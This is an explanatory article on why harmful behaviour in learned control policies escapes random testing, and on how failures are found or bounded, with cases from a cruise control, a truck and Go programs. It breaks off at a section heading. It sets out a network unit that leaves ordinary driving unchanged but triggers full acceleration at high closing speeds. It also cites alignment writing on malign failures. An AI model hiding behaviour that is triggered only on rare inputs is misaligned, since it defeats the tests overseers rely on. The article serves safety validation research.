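# Rare input regions in learned control policies: how harmful behaviour escapes testing, and how it is found or bounded

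## What a rare input region is and why random testing misses it

A control policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, turns what it observes into an action. In a learned policy, this rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, which a training procedure sets by rewarding good results over many trial runs. People can seldom read the rule off the weights, so they judge a learned policy mostly by running it and watching what happens. This works for frequent behaviour but can miss harm that a policy does only in a few situations that the test runs seldom or never contain. Those situations form a rare input region, which is a set of observations or situations with very low, possibly zero, probability under the test distribution. The test distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur during evaluation. It may differ considerably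 from the deployment distribution, which is the corresponding set of probabilities in actual use.

### A cruise control as the example

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cruise control to damp stop-and-go waves, the ripples of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic and waste fuel. Such controllers were tested on public roads in November 2022 (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, 2024), using 100 cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithms behind this test, which was, as of 2023, the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

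At each step the policy receives an observation, which for this cruise control is mainly the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front, the gap between them, and some delayed information about traffic further down the road. The policy returns one number, an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The state is everything that affects what happens next. The sensors miss much of it, such as the car two places ahead or a van whose driver is about to change lanes. Two different states can therefore produce the same observation and so the same action. An episode is one run from start to end. In training, each episode was a random 50-second cut from one of four recorded drives. For evaluation, the team used six other drives at full length.

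The recordings do not determine which situations the policy will meet, because its own actions affect them. This controller smooths traffic by opening larger gaps, which give other drivers room to cut in. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) study imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert. They write d_π for the average distribution of states that results from following a policy π for T steps. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, compared with about Tε if it stayed in those states, because one mistake can lead it into states that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. With 50 decisions per episode and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that is up to 0.25 expected mistakes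 per episode instead of 0.005.

Their remedy is to collect the expert's answers on the states the learner itself reaches. From the start, reinforcement learning, which was used to train the cruise control, trains the policy on states it reaches itself, but only those the simulator can produce. The training simulator had a single lane, so no car ever cut in.

### Rare, absent, or rare only in testing

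For some of the evaluation runs, Lichtlé and colleagues added a model of lane changes with probabilities fitted to data from the same highway. When a car cuts in, the model draws its position from a normal distribution and then clips the draw to keep the gap safe. A tight but safe cut-in is rare because it lies in the tail of the distribution, but enough runs will eventually include one. Real drivers also cut in too close, but the clipping gives unsafe cut-ins probability zero, so no number of runs will include one.

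An adversary can make a rare input common. For example, a controller might misbehave when the car in front brakes in a peculiar rhythm. Ordinary traffic might almost never produce that rhythm by chance, but a driver who discovers it can produce it on every trip.

Let q be the probability that a test episode enters some region, and f the probability that the policy does harm once it is there. Random testing measures the product qf. In deployment, the region contributes q′f to the failure probability, where q′ is the probability of entering the region under the deployment distribution. If the region is rare but deployment is much like testing, q′ is close to q and the measured product is a fair guide. If the region is absent from testing, q is zero and so is the product, however large f may be. If an adversary controls the inputs, q′ can approach 1 while q stays tiny. The failure probability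 in deployment then approaches f, about which the tests provide almost no data.

Researchers also differ over what an adversary may do. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on testing trained agents, restricts the adversary to situations that the agent's own environment could generate. Earlier attacks on learned policies went outside that set. The restriction makes the results easier to interpret, since one can estimate the probability of a failure inside the environment's distribution. It also means that the adversary cannot test unsafe cut-ins if the environment excludes them.

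All of this depends on what counts as harm. From here on, failure probability means the chance that a run (or a single step, where stated) ends in a predefined harm under a named distribution. In the cruise control example, a hand-written failsafe overrides the network and brakes at the maximum rate whenever the estimated time to collision is six seconds or less. This removes many dangerous situations without any testing of the network. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop, so neither the failsafe nor any policy with the same braking limit can stop in time if an obstacle first appears 100 metres ahead. The tester has to decide whether to count such a crash as a failure.

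### The price of a clean record

Suppose a policy fails with probability p per episode, and test episodes are independent draws from the test distribution. The probability of running n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) for small p. A tester who runs 1/p episodes, which produce one failure on average, still has about a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now turn the calculation round. The tester has seen n clean episodes and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that p lies below some bound e. The claim is justified if a policy sitting exactly at the bound would produce so clean a record at most 5% of the time:

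(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

The numerator is −2.996, and for small e the denominator is close to −e. So n is about 3/e, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/e. If exactly one failure occurs, n is about 4.7/e for 95% confidence.

For e = 10⁻⁸, the rule requires 300 million episodes without a failure. At 50 seconds per episode, the cruise control would need about 475 years of driving. Uesato and colleagues motivate the same bound with a car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, and so should not deploy a car whose failure probability exceeds 10⁻⁸ per mile. They estimate that testing for this would take at least 100 million miles. A car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that far without an accident, so 95% confidence requires about 300 million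 miles.

Real accident figures lead to similar distances. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, use data from New York's 13,437 medallion taxis, which drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, a company would need to drive roughly 400 million miles without such a crash, which would take the whole taxi fleet about five months. Koopman and Wagner call their test lengths optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the tests are representative and that faults arrive independently. It also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero whenever the network is retrained.

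Simulation makes it practical to run more episodes, but raises the question of whether the simulator's distribution resembles the road's. Even in simulation, testers may run too few episodes to see a rare failure. One simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who stopped after 10,000 would have had a 91% chance of seeing no fall. The unit of the bound also matters, because a risk that looks negligible per episode accumulates with running time.

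However many tests are run, the rule bounds failure probability only under the test distribution. For example, three hundred million failure-free episodes with clipped cut-ins provide no evidence about the failure probability with unclipped ones.

### What an average score leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually measures success by average return, which is the reward summed over an episode and then averaged over many episodes. When rewards have a narrow range, a disaster can reduce the total by at most one episode's worth of reward. A policy that earns 1,000 in a good episode and nothing in a failed one, and fails once in 100,000 episodes, averages 999.99. The 0.01 difference is too small to notice among the ordinary variation between episodes. The main reported result for the cruise control is a fuel saving of over 15% on drives with many stop-and-go waves, with the controller in 4% of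 the cars. Its reward penalises fuel use, harsh acceleration, gaps outside a permitted range and needlessly long gaps. A collision once in 100 million episodes would barely change any of these averages.

The penalty for a failure can instead reflect its full harm. The true average is then the right quantity to look at, but it is hard to estimate by sampling. Suppose each clean mile scores 1 and each crash scores −100 million, as in the car company's calculation. A car that crashes once in a million miles loses about 99 per mile on average and should never be released. But a 100,000-mile test has a 90% chance of recording no crash, in which case the measured average is exactly 1.

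Uesato and colleagues give the general form using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. If losses lie between 0 and a, then a² ln(1/δ) / (2t²) samples are enough to establish, with confidence 1 − δ, that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by no more than t. Raising a from 1 to 10⁸ multiplies that number by 10¹⁶. This overstates how many samples a tester needs, because the inequality depends only on the range of the losses and not on how rarely the large ones occur. The 3/e rule gives a more realistic number, which is already too large to be practical.

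The same arithmetic applies to training, which adjusts the weights to improve an average over sampled episodes. A region with probability q affects that average in proportion to q, and a region that is never sampled does not affect it at all. Two networks that differ only in an unsampled region get the same score, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

Such a pair is easy to construct. The cruise control's network has four hidden layers of 64 units, and each unit passes its input through the function tanh, which is flat near −1 for low inputs and flat near +1 for high ones. Add a unit that computes tanh(20 × (c − 25)), where c is the speed in metres per second at which the car is closing on the one in front. Whenever c is below 20, the unit's output is −1 to more decimal places than a computer normally stores, and a constant in the next layer can cancel it. The enlarged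 network then drives through ordinary traffic exactly as before. When c reaches 30 the output is +1, and later layers can turn that jump into full acceleration. (The failsafe would catch this particular case, which is a good argument for failsafes.)

The construction proves that good behaviour on common inputs does not logically constrain behaviour on rare ones. It does not prove that training produces such units, and there is some evidence of benign generalisation. Lichtlé and colleagues report that their controller coped with lane changes and with drives it had not trained on. But Uesato and colleagues point to the literature on adversarial examples, inputs on which a system with excellent average performance fails badly. They also tested 50 successive versions of a humanoid agent for 160,000 episodes each. Reliability rose and fell during training, although average return in such work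 usually climbs fairly steadily, and the final version was not a safe choice. They attribute this to failures being so rare during training that the process hardly learned from them. This result comes from one agent in one simulator, so it shows that average performance can be a poor guide to rare behaviour, but not how often this happens.

### Catastrophes and the worst case in AI alignment

The concern entered AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, largely through blog posts. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, each episode produces a transcript of observations and actions, along with a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle,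 which for weak systems can be a human reviewer, marks a transcript as catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. The braking problem above, with the obstacle at 100 metres, would not count as a catastrophe if the car did all it could, because the car would not have made a catastrophically bad decision.

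Christiano scored reward and the probability of catastrophe separately, so that no amount of saved fuel could offset a crash. Because the oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, an agent can learn from catastrophes that never happened. With unlimited queries, one could search every possible environment for a catastrophic transcript, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds no more. But the search grows exponentially, so Christiano proposed adversarial training instead, in which a second agent plays the role of the environment and learns to provoke catastrophes. He did not expect this to be enough on its own.

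The later post *Online Learning 2* presents Jessica Taylor's idea for reducing the number of trials needed in a bandit problem, where a learner must find the best of several options by trying them. Standard algorithms need enormous numbers of trials when the tolerated risk is very small, because dangerous inputs seldom come up. Taylor proposes sampling inputs according to a guess about which ones are dangerous. If the guess never underweights a dangerous input by more than a known factor, the number of trials depends on that factor rather than on how small the tolerated risk is. The post concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find. Its sequel, *Online Learning 3*, calls the model oversimplified, partly because the learner's examples come from a fixed distribution.

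Christiano later framed the problem in terms of worst-case performance, meaning that a powerful system should never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly on an unfamiliar input, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought only malign failures had to be eliminated in the worst case. He hoped this would be feasible because competent behaviour needs machinery that training has built and exercised, which should be detectable inside the network even when it runs on ordinary inputs. This argument does not cover the stray tanh unit, which needs no such machinery.

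The same worry appears in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), which argues that a very capable system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe within a few actions, and so has to be right every time or very nearly so.

### Four aims

Work on rare failures has several aims, and success at one can contribute little to another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides a common notation, in which x is everything the environment does during an episode, p(x) is the probability of x, and f(x) is the resulting course of events. A safety property requires that some bad event does not occur.

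Failure search, which engineers call falsification, means looking for any x for which f(x) violates the property. A single example proves that a failure exists, while an unsuccessful search may add some confidence that there are none but can't prove it. Corso and colleagues also describe searching for the most likely failure, which is the violating x with the highest p(x).

Estimating the failure probability means finding the total probability of all violating x. The result depends on p(x), so a wrong model of traffic gives a wrong estimate. When failures are rare, the usual method is importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to fail and then reweights the results so that the estimate still refers to the original distribution. Uesato and colleagues point out that estimation is harder than search. A search can stop at one failure, but an estimate will tend to be too low unless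 the tester samples every kind of failure that has non-negligible probability.

A proof that no failure exists must cover every x in a stated set, including those where p(x) is zero. It could therefore cover the unsafe cut-ins that random testing can never reach, if the set includes them. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Corso and colleagues exclude these methods from their survey, noting that such proofs are possible for small neural networks but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large.

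The remaining aim is to explain the policy, so that a person can predict what it will do. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on safety-critical systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers explainability alongside falsification, probability estimation and formal methods. A common approach is to build a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree, that imitates the policy and can be examined by people or verifiers. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of sampled inputs on which it chooses the same action as the policy. Because fidelity is an average over samples, a tree could match the altered cruise control on every sampled moment of ordinary traffic and still have no branch for closing speeds above 25 metres per second.

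## Searching simulations for rare failures: a humanoid, a racing car and a truck

A simulator lets the tester choose which situations to run instead of waiting for bad ones to come up. Choosing well is hard because a reliable agent provides hardly any failures to learn from. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from failures that the same agent had made earlier in its training, when it was weaker. Their agents are old and small by current standards, but the method can be used both to search for failures and to estimate their probability, and later methods share its main weakness.

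### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Each episode began in a randomly drawn standing pose and counted as a failure if the humanoid fell. The second drove a car on a randomly shaped track in the racing simulator TORCS, and failed if the car hit a wall. The tester could choose the start x, meaning the pose or the track, but not the other random events in the episode, so the same start could end in failure on one run and not on the next.

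Their central tool is a failure predictor, a small neural network f that estimates the probability f(x) that an episode starting from x ends in failure. Evaluating it takes almost no computation compared with simulating an episode. The team drew 10,000 poses (or 1,000 tracks) at random, simulated only the one with the highest f(x), and repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. They used fresh draws because the predictor might be wrong about any one start. If it were perfect, the fastest search would be to simulate the start with the highest f(x) repeatedly.

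The predictor needs failures to learn from. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes after training on fewer than 300,000, so a test as long as the training would have produced about three falls. Earlier versions of the agent fell far more often, and the training records already included those falls. The team discarded the beginning of training, when the agent failed constantly, and trained the predictor on the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. Along with each episode's starting conditions, the predictor received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that it could learn how failures changed as the agent improved.

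A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g(x) measures how hard the start x is and h(θ) measures how unreliable the agent version described by θ is. If h is 100 times larger for a weak version than for the final one, the weak version supplies 100 times as many failures per run from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final version, but this does no harm because h multiplies the failure probability of every start by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

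The search figures in the following table are medians over five agents of each kind, and the reduction is the median of the five individual ratios.

| | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Expected episodes to find a failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Reduction in search episodes | 3,100-fold | 198-fold |
| Episodes to estimate risk within a factor of three, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
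| Episodes to estimate risk within a factor of three, with predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

### From a search to an estimate

A tester who runs only hard starts will see far too many failures, so the raw failure count no longer measures the failure probability. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the density of a start under the test distribution and q(x) its density under the distribution from which the tester actually draws, which is called the proposal. Let Cₜ be 1 if run t fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n runs is

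P̂ = (1/n) Σ WₜCₜ, where Wₜ = p(Xₜ) / q(Xₜ).

If the proposal q draws a start ten times as often as it would normally occur, a failure from that start counts as one tenth of a failure. On average, P̂ equals the true failure probability as long as q can draw every start that can fail. Under that condition, the choice of q affects only how widely the estimates scatter around that probability.

The scatter is smallest when the average of (WC)² is smallest. Since C is either 0 or 1, C² equals C, and its average at a given start is the true failure probability there, f\*(x). The quantity to minimise is therefore the sum (or integral) over all starts of p(x)²f\*(x)/q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum occurs at

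q(x) ∝ √f\*(x) · p(x).

In practice the tester uses the predictor f in place of the unknown f\*. To sample from this proposal, the tester draws a start from the test distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again.

The square root comes from the randomness that the tester can't control. Corso and colleagues treat the case where x includes everything random in the episode, so each x either fails or does not. The probability of failure given x is then 0 or 1, which taking the square root doesn't change, and the ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to p(x). Its estimate would have no variance, but nobody can construct it exactly because that requires the overall failure probability, which the tester is trying to find.

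With uncontrolled randomness, taking the square root of f makes a large difference. Suppose one pose in 1,000 is awkward and leads to a fall 1 time in 100, while all other poses lead to one once in 100 million, so that the overall failure probability is about 1 in 100,000. The square-root rule draws awkward poses about half of the time and needs roughly 250 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. Drawing in proportion to f itself would choose awkward poses 99.9% of the time, but the scatter would be exactly as large as in random testing, because a fall from an ordinary pose would carry a weight of about 1,000.

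For the two real agents, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed for an estimate by a factor of 34 (humanoid) and about 14 (car), at 95% confidence. These gains are far smaller than those in search.

They were still large enough to affect which agent a tester would pick. When Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of their 50 humanoid versions, 36 never failed in random testing, which left no basis for choosing among them. Most of the 36 had not been tested enough to show a failure. In the 160,000-episode runs, which took 231 days of processor time in all, only two versions never fell. The version chosen using the predictor-based estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

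### When the proposal misses a failure mode

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier, weaker versions. They also tried a simpler search, rerunning every start that had caused a failure in training. This usually found a humanoid fall sooner than random testing, but one agent had learned to handle all of its old failures and still fell from other poses.

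Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) tested the predictor independently in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, with mixed results. They trained a controller to brake a car before an obstacle, on a road with a patch of different friction. The predictor's performance varied greatly depending on how training progressed. They explain that policies do not improve steadily, so an earlier version's failures can become useless for predicting the final version's. Even so, the predictor needed an average of 24 episodes to find a failure over ten searches, compared with 30,298 for random testing. Sampling from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the recorded failures needed only 6.

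Engineers call a group of failures that come about in a similar way a failure mode. These results are about search, which succeeds if the weak and strong versions share a single failure mode, whereas estimating the probability of failure requires them to share every mode that matters. The estimate is at risk when the proposal distribution almost never samples one of those modes.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) analyses this danger with a one-dimensional example. The following numbers illustrate it. Suppose a sideways gust follows a normal distribution, and a vehicle leaves the road if the gust exceeds 4 standard deviations to the right or 3 to the left. The failure probability is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from the left. A tester who knows only about the failures on the right might use a proposal centred on 4. After 10,000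 draws, the estimate will be close to 0.000032, with an apparent standard error of about 2%. The estimate is 44 times too low, but the tester could not detect the error from the samples.

The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, but it relies on failures too rare for any tester to see. The proposal produces a left-hand failure about once in 800 billion draws, and each one carries a weight of around a billion, which brings the long-run average up to the right value.

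This undermines one argument of Uesato and colleagues, that their estimator must have covered all the failures because its variance would have become very large if it had badly undersampled any. The true variance would become very large, but the variance measured in an experiment can stay small, as it does in the gust example. Their better evidence is a direct comparison with failure rates that they measured by random testing, using 20 million episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. This comparison is convincing for those agents, but a tester who can run that many random episodes doesn't need importance sampling.

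Two safeguards partly protect against missed failure modes. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, and the humanoid predictor gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. Both tendencies spread the sampling more widely. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the testing needed, and using the random result if it contains several failures. In the gust example, 10,000 random draws would contain about 14 failures, enough to reveal the error. If the missed mode had a probability of one in a million, the same number of draws would almost certainly contain no failures from it.

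*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* proposes a more cautious method, which first learns a region that is sure to contain all the failures and then estimates the probability of that region. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee depends on the assumption that any disturbance more extreme than one that causes a failure will also cause a failure. This is reasonable for gusts but much less so for a neural network, which may fail at a moderate input and handle a larger one correctly.

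Not every missed mode matters. If the vehicle in the example could withstand gusts from the left of up to 6 standard deviations, ignoring failures from that side would change the estimate by about 0.003%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) studies such cases, because finding every mode can require too much computation when the disturbance has many dimensions. However, a tester has to know roughly how likely a mode is before deciding to ignore it.

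### Two ways to disturb a truck

Uesato and colleagues varied only the start of an episode. A tester can also disturb the agent at every time step, which allows vastly more tests. Warner, Eddy and colleagues, from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, did this to a commercial driving system for trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026). They say the truck's planner selects a path using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises it, with safety overrides on top, so it is not a single neural network. But their methods treat the planner as a black box, so they also apply to a learned policy.

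In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the testers add an error to the car's position as the truck perceives it. A noise model specifies how likely each error is. Along the road, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. Sideways errors are much smaller. The team chose these figures as an upper limit rather than measuring them on a real sensor, reasoning that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

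Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the errors. At each step the adversary observes the simulation and picks an error, the truck plans using the false position, and the simulation advances. The adversary's reward for the step is the logarithm of the error's density under the noise model, so a less likely error gives a lower reward. If the truck collides, the episode ends without further penalty. If the episode ends without a collision, the adversary receives a fixed penalty plus one proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles. The distance term lets the adversary measure its progress before it has caused any crashes. Uesato and colleagues needed the weaker agents because their only signal was whether a failure had occurred.

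Because log densities add, the rewards over an episode that ends in a collision sum to the log density of the whole sequence of errors. The best possible adversary therefore produces the most likely sequence that causes a collision. In practice, the results also depend on the size of the penalties. In preliminary runs, a fixed penalty of 500 led to collisions in 45% of episodes. A fixed penalty of 10,000 raised this to 96%, but the errors were much less likely.

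The method's main limitation is that it searches for a single best sequence. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) points out that, with enough training, the method's top results are all small variations on one failure.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues instead try to sample from the distribution of all failures, drawing each in proportion to its density under the noise model. They use a diffusion model, the kind of generative network used in many image generators. In training, a procedure adds noise to example data in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then turn fresh noise into new examples.

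Here the examples are sequences of sensor errors. The procedure starts with random sequences from the noise model, simulates each one, and records how close the vehicles came. It then sets a distance threshold so that a fixed share of the sequences (30% in the truck study) fall below it, and trains the diffusion model on those. The model also receives the distance each sequence led to, so the tester can use it to generate sequences that should bring the vehicles closer. The tester simulates the new sequences, lowers the threshold, adds the results to the data and retrains. The loop stops when the threshold reaches the distance that counts as a collision.

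Delecki and colleagues tried this on five problems, including an aircraft autopilot with 1,200 random numbers per run. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, they needed two billion random simulations, or 520 days of computing, to establish the true failure distribution for comparison. Their own method was limited to 100,000 simulations. With that many, random testing would have had about a 5% chance of finding even one failure. They report that their method covered the different failure modes better than earlier methods did.

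*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for sensor noise in a simulated car. It compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples so far. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions and far too many from a third, which was relatively rare.

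### What the truck collisions mean

Random testing of the truck produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure probability per episode, for this scenario and noise model. After 1,000 training episodes, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further episodes. Diffusion-based sampling reached only about 3% after the same amount of training. Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem for that method, so the low rate may partly reflect short training.

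None of these percentages measures how often the truck would crash. The 94.6% is the success rate of an adversary trying to cause collisions. To estimate a failure probability, the testers would have to weight each collision, as in importance sampling. Lipkis and Agogino did this for adaptive stress testing on a toy problem, an aircraft landing in gusts, where they could calculate the true failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After training the adversary, they drew 10 million further episodes and obtained 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is close, although the standard error was over 40% of the estimate. They also warn that an adversary that has not finished learning consistently leads to underestimates, for the reason the gust example illustrates.

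Warner and colleagues instead compare the collisions by log density. The average was −2,870 for adaptive stress testing and −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling, and they describe the diffusion results as about as likely as ordinary random runs. The difference suggests that the diffusion model needed smaller errors. But a collision with a log density typical of random runs can still depend on a pattern that random noise would almost never produce, because density doesn't measure the probability of the pattern. For example, a sequence of 100 errors that all lie exactly one standard deviation to the left has about the same density as a typical random sequence, yet the chance that 100 independent errors all fall on the left is about 1 in 10³⁰.

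But a real sensor could easily produce this pattern. A misaligned camera might place every car 20 centimetres too far to the left for hours. Its errors would be within the limit, but the noise model treats each time step separately and so gives such persistent errors a near-zero probability. The argument that a sensor within the limit is at least as safe as the simulation therefore holds for the size of the errors but not necessarily for their pattern. Warner and colleagues did not examine how well their simulated failures carry over to real trucks.

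To find out what the collisions had in common, the team applied principal component analysis to 300 of those from adaptive stress testing. This standard technique takes long lists of numbers, here the errors at successive time steps, and finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation among them. The sideways errors were similar across collisions. The errors along the road varied more, and the first three patterns explained only 40% of their variation. The team then sorted the patterns by similarity into three groups and converted each group back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an eigenfailure. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario the team tried.

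The grouping gives engineers three problems to investigate instead of 300 recordings. It also exposed a flaw in the search. The adversary had learned to shift the car's apparent position unnecessarily to the right before the leftward shift that caused the collision. But the analysis can group only the failures it receives, and adaptive stress testing tends to converge on one pattern, so the truck may have other ways to fail that the search missed.

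### Could the policy have avoided the failure?

A search for collisions alone will also return some that no driver could have prevented. Of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner. Preventing the four would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's physical limit.

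The braking limit is a rough criterion, however, because it shows when the truck could no longer stop but not whether an earlier decision had put it in that position. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the estimated time to collision had already dropped below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact. Earlier braking might have prevented a collision if the gap had been closing for two seconds, though nothing may have helped if a car swerved in at the last moment.

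Action-policy testing, a line of work in automated planning, makes this distinction precise. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) call a state safe if some policy, not necessarily the one under test, can avoid harm from there whatever happens. A safe state is a bug if the tested policy can still end in harm from there. For example, there is a bug if a car accelerates into a wall, but not if an object crashes into a car that could do nothing to avoid it.

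A bug does not show which decision was wrong. If the car turned a corner 27 steps before it hit the wall, the state at the corner is also a bug, although turning may have been sensible. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as a decision that can take the agent from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. In the truck's case, the fault would be the planner's last decision that gave up a guaranteed way to stay safe.

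Their procedure has three stages. The first looks for runs that end in harm by steering the random outcomes towards states close to harm. The second checks whether the states along such a run were safe. It tries alternative actions and accepts one only if all its possible outcomes are also safe. A state also counts as safe if the agent can keep cycling through the same states forever without harm. The third stage works backwards along the run to find the faults. On test problems ranging from sliding-tile puzzles to following another car, their best method identified at least one fault in 86% of the harmful runs, and exactly one in most of these. Confirming that a state was a bug usually took a fraction of a second.

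The approach needs a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, which simulators of highway traffic do not provide. It also assumes that the policy observes the complete state. The truck acted on false positions, so there may have been a better action that the planner had no reason to choose. An apparent fault in the planner may therefore be a problem with perception.

Another difficulty is that the definition counts a state as safe only if some policy can guarantee safety. Suppose a car is heading for a wall it cannot steer around, and its brakes fail once in a million times. No policy can guarantee safety, so the state is not safe, and accelerating towards the wall does not count as a fault. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) instead call a state bad only if every policy leads to harm with probability 1, so the car is not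 in a bad state. They test agents near the boundary of the bad states, because an agent in a hopeless position shows nothing about what it has learned. Many states are neither safe nor bad by these definitions. To judge a policy in them, a tester would have to compare its failure probability with that of the best alternative, which again requires estimating small probabilities.

Testers can sometimes use a simpler comparison to show that a crash was avoidable, without calculating what the best policy would do. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that pairs each state with an easier one, such as the same road with one obstacle fewer. Any solution to the harder state also works in the easier one, so if the policy crashes only on the easier road, the crash was avoidable. The method misses every bug where the policy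 fails in both states.

Uesato and colleagues took a related precaution with their humanoid. They drew its starting poses from runs in which a separately trained agent had stayed on its feet, so they knew that standing was possible from each pose. The braking study had no such filter. In its simpler version, only the car's initial speed varied, with a mean of 38 miles per hour and a standard deviation of 11, and random testing found a failure about once in 10,700 episodes. About one car in 10,000 would exceed 79 miles per hour, and stopping from that speed within the available 100 metres requires braking at more than 6 metres per second squared. The failures may therefore include cars that were going too fast for any controller to stop in time, in which case finding them quickly is weak evidence about the learned controller.

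The distinction also matters for repair, because retraining can only remove failures that some policy could avoid. Eniser and colleagues used the bugs they found as additional starting points during training in six simulated environments. They counted any state where the policy did worse than it could have as a bug, even if it didn't crash. The number of bugs fell clearly in two environments and slightly in two more, and results were mixed in the other two. The researchers suspect that in hard environments the policy loses its ability to handle ordinary starts while it trains on the bugs, and that it overfits when there are few bugs.

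## Go programs beaten by positions they almost never met

The adversary that attacked the truck's planner could falsify its sensor readings. An opponent in a two-player game can only make legal moves, but even those may be enough to create situations that were rare in a policy's training. Many game-playing policies learn by self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself, so their training covers only the positions that arise in those games.

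In a game like Go, the probability of a sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities with which each player chooses its own. Suppose a dangerous position arises after ten particular moves by each side. The policy makes its own ten with probability 0.9 each, because they look good, but if it were playing the other side, it would make that side's ten with probability 0.01 each. In self-play, the whole sequence then has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹. If an opponent always makes its ten moves, only the policy's moves are uncertain, and the position arises in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of games. The opponent can raise this percentage by looking for sequences in which the policy's replies are more predictable. A policy trained to exploit one particular opponent in this way is called an adversarial policy, and its opponent is called the victim.

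### A blocker that never stands up

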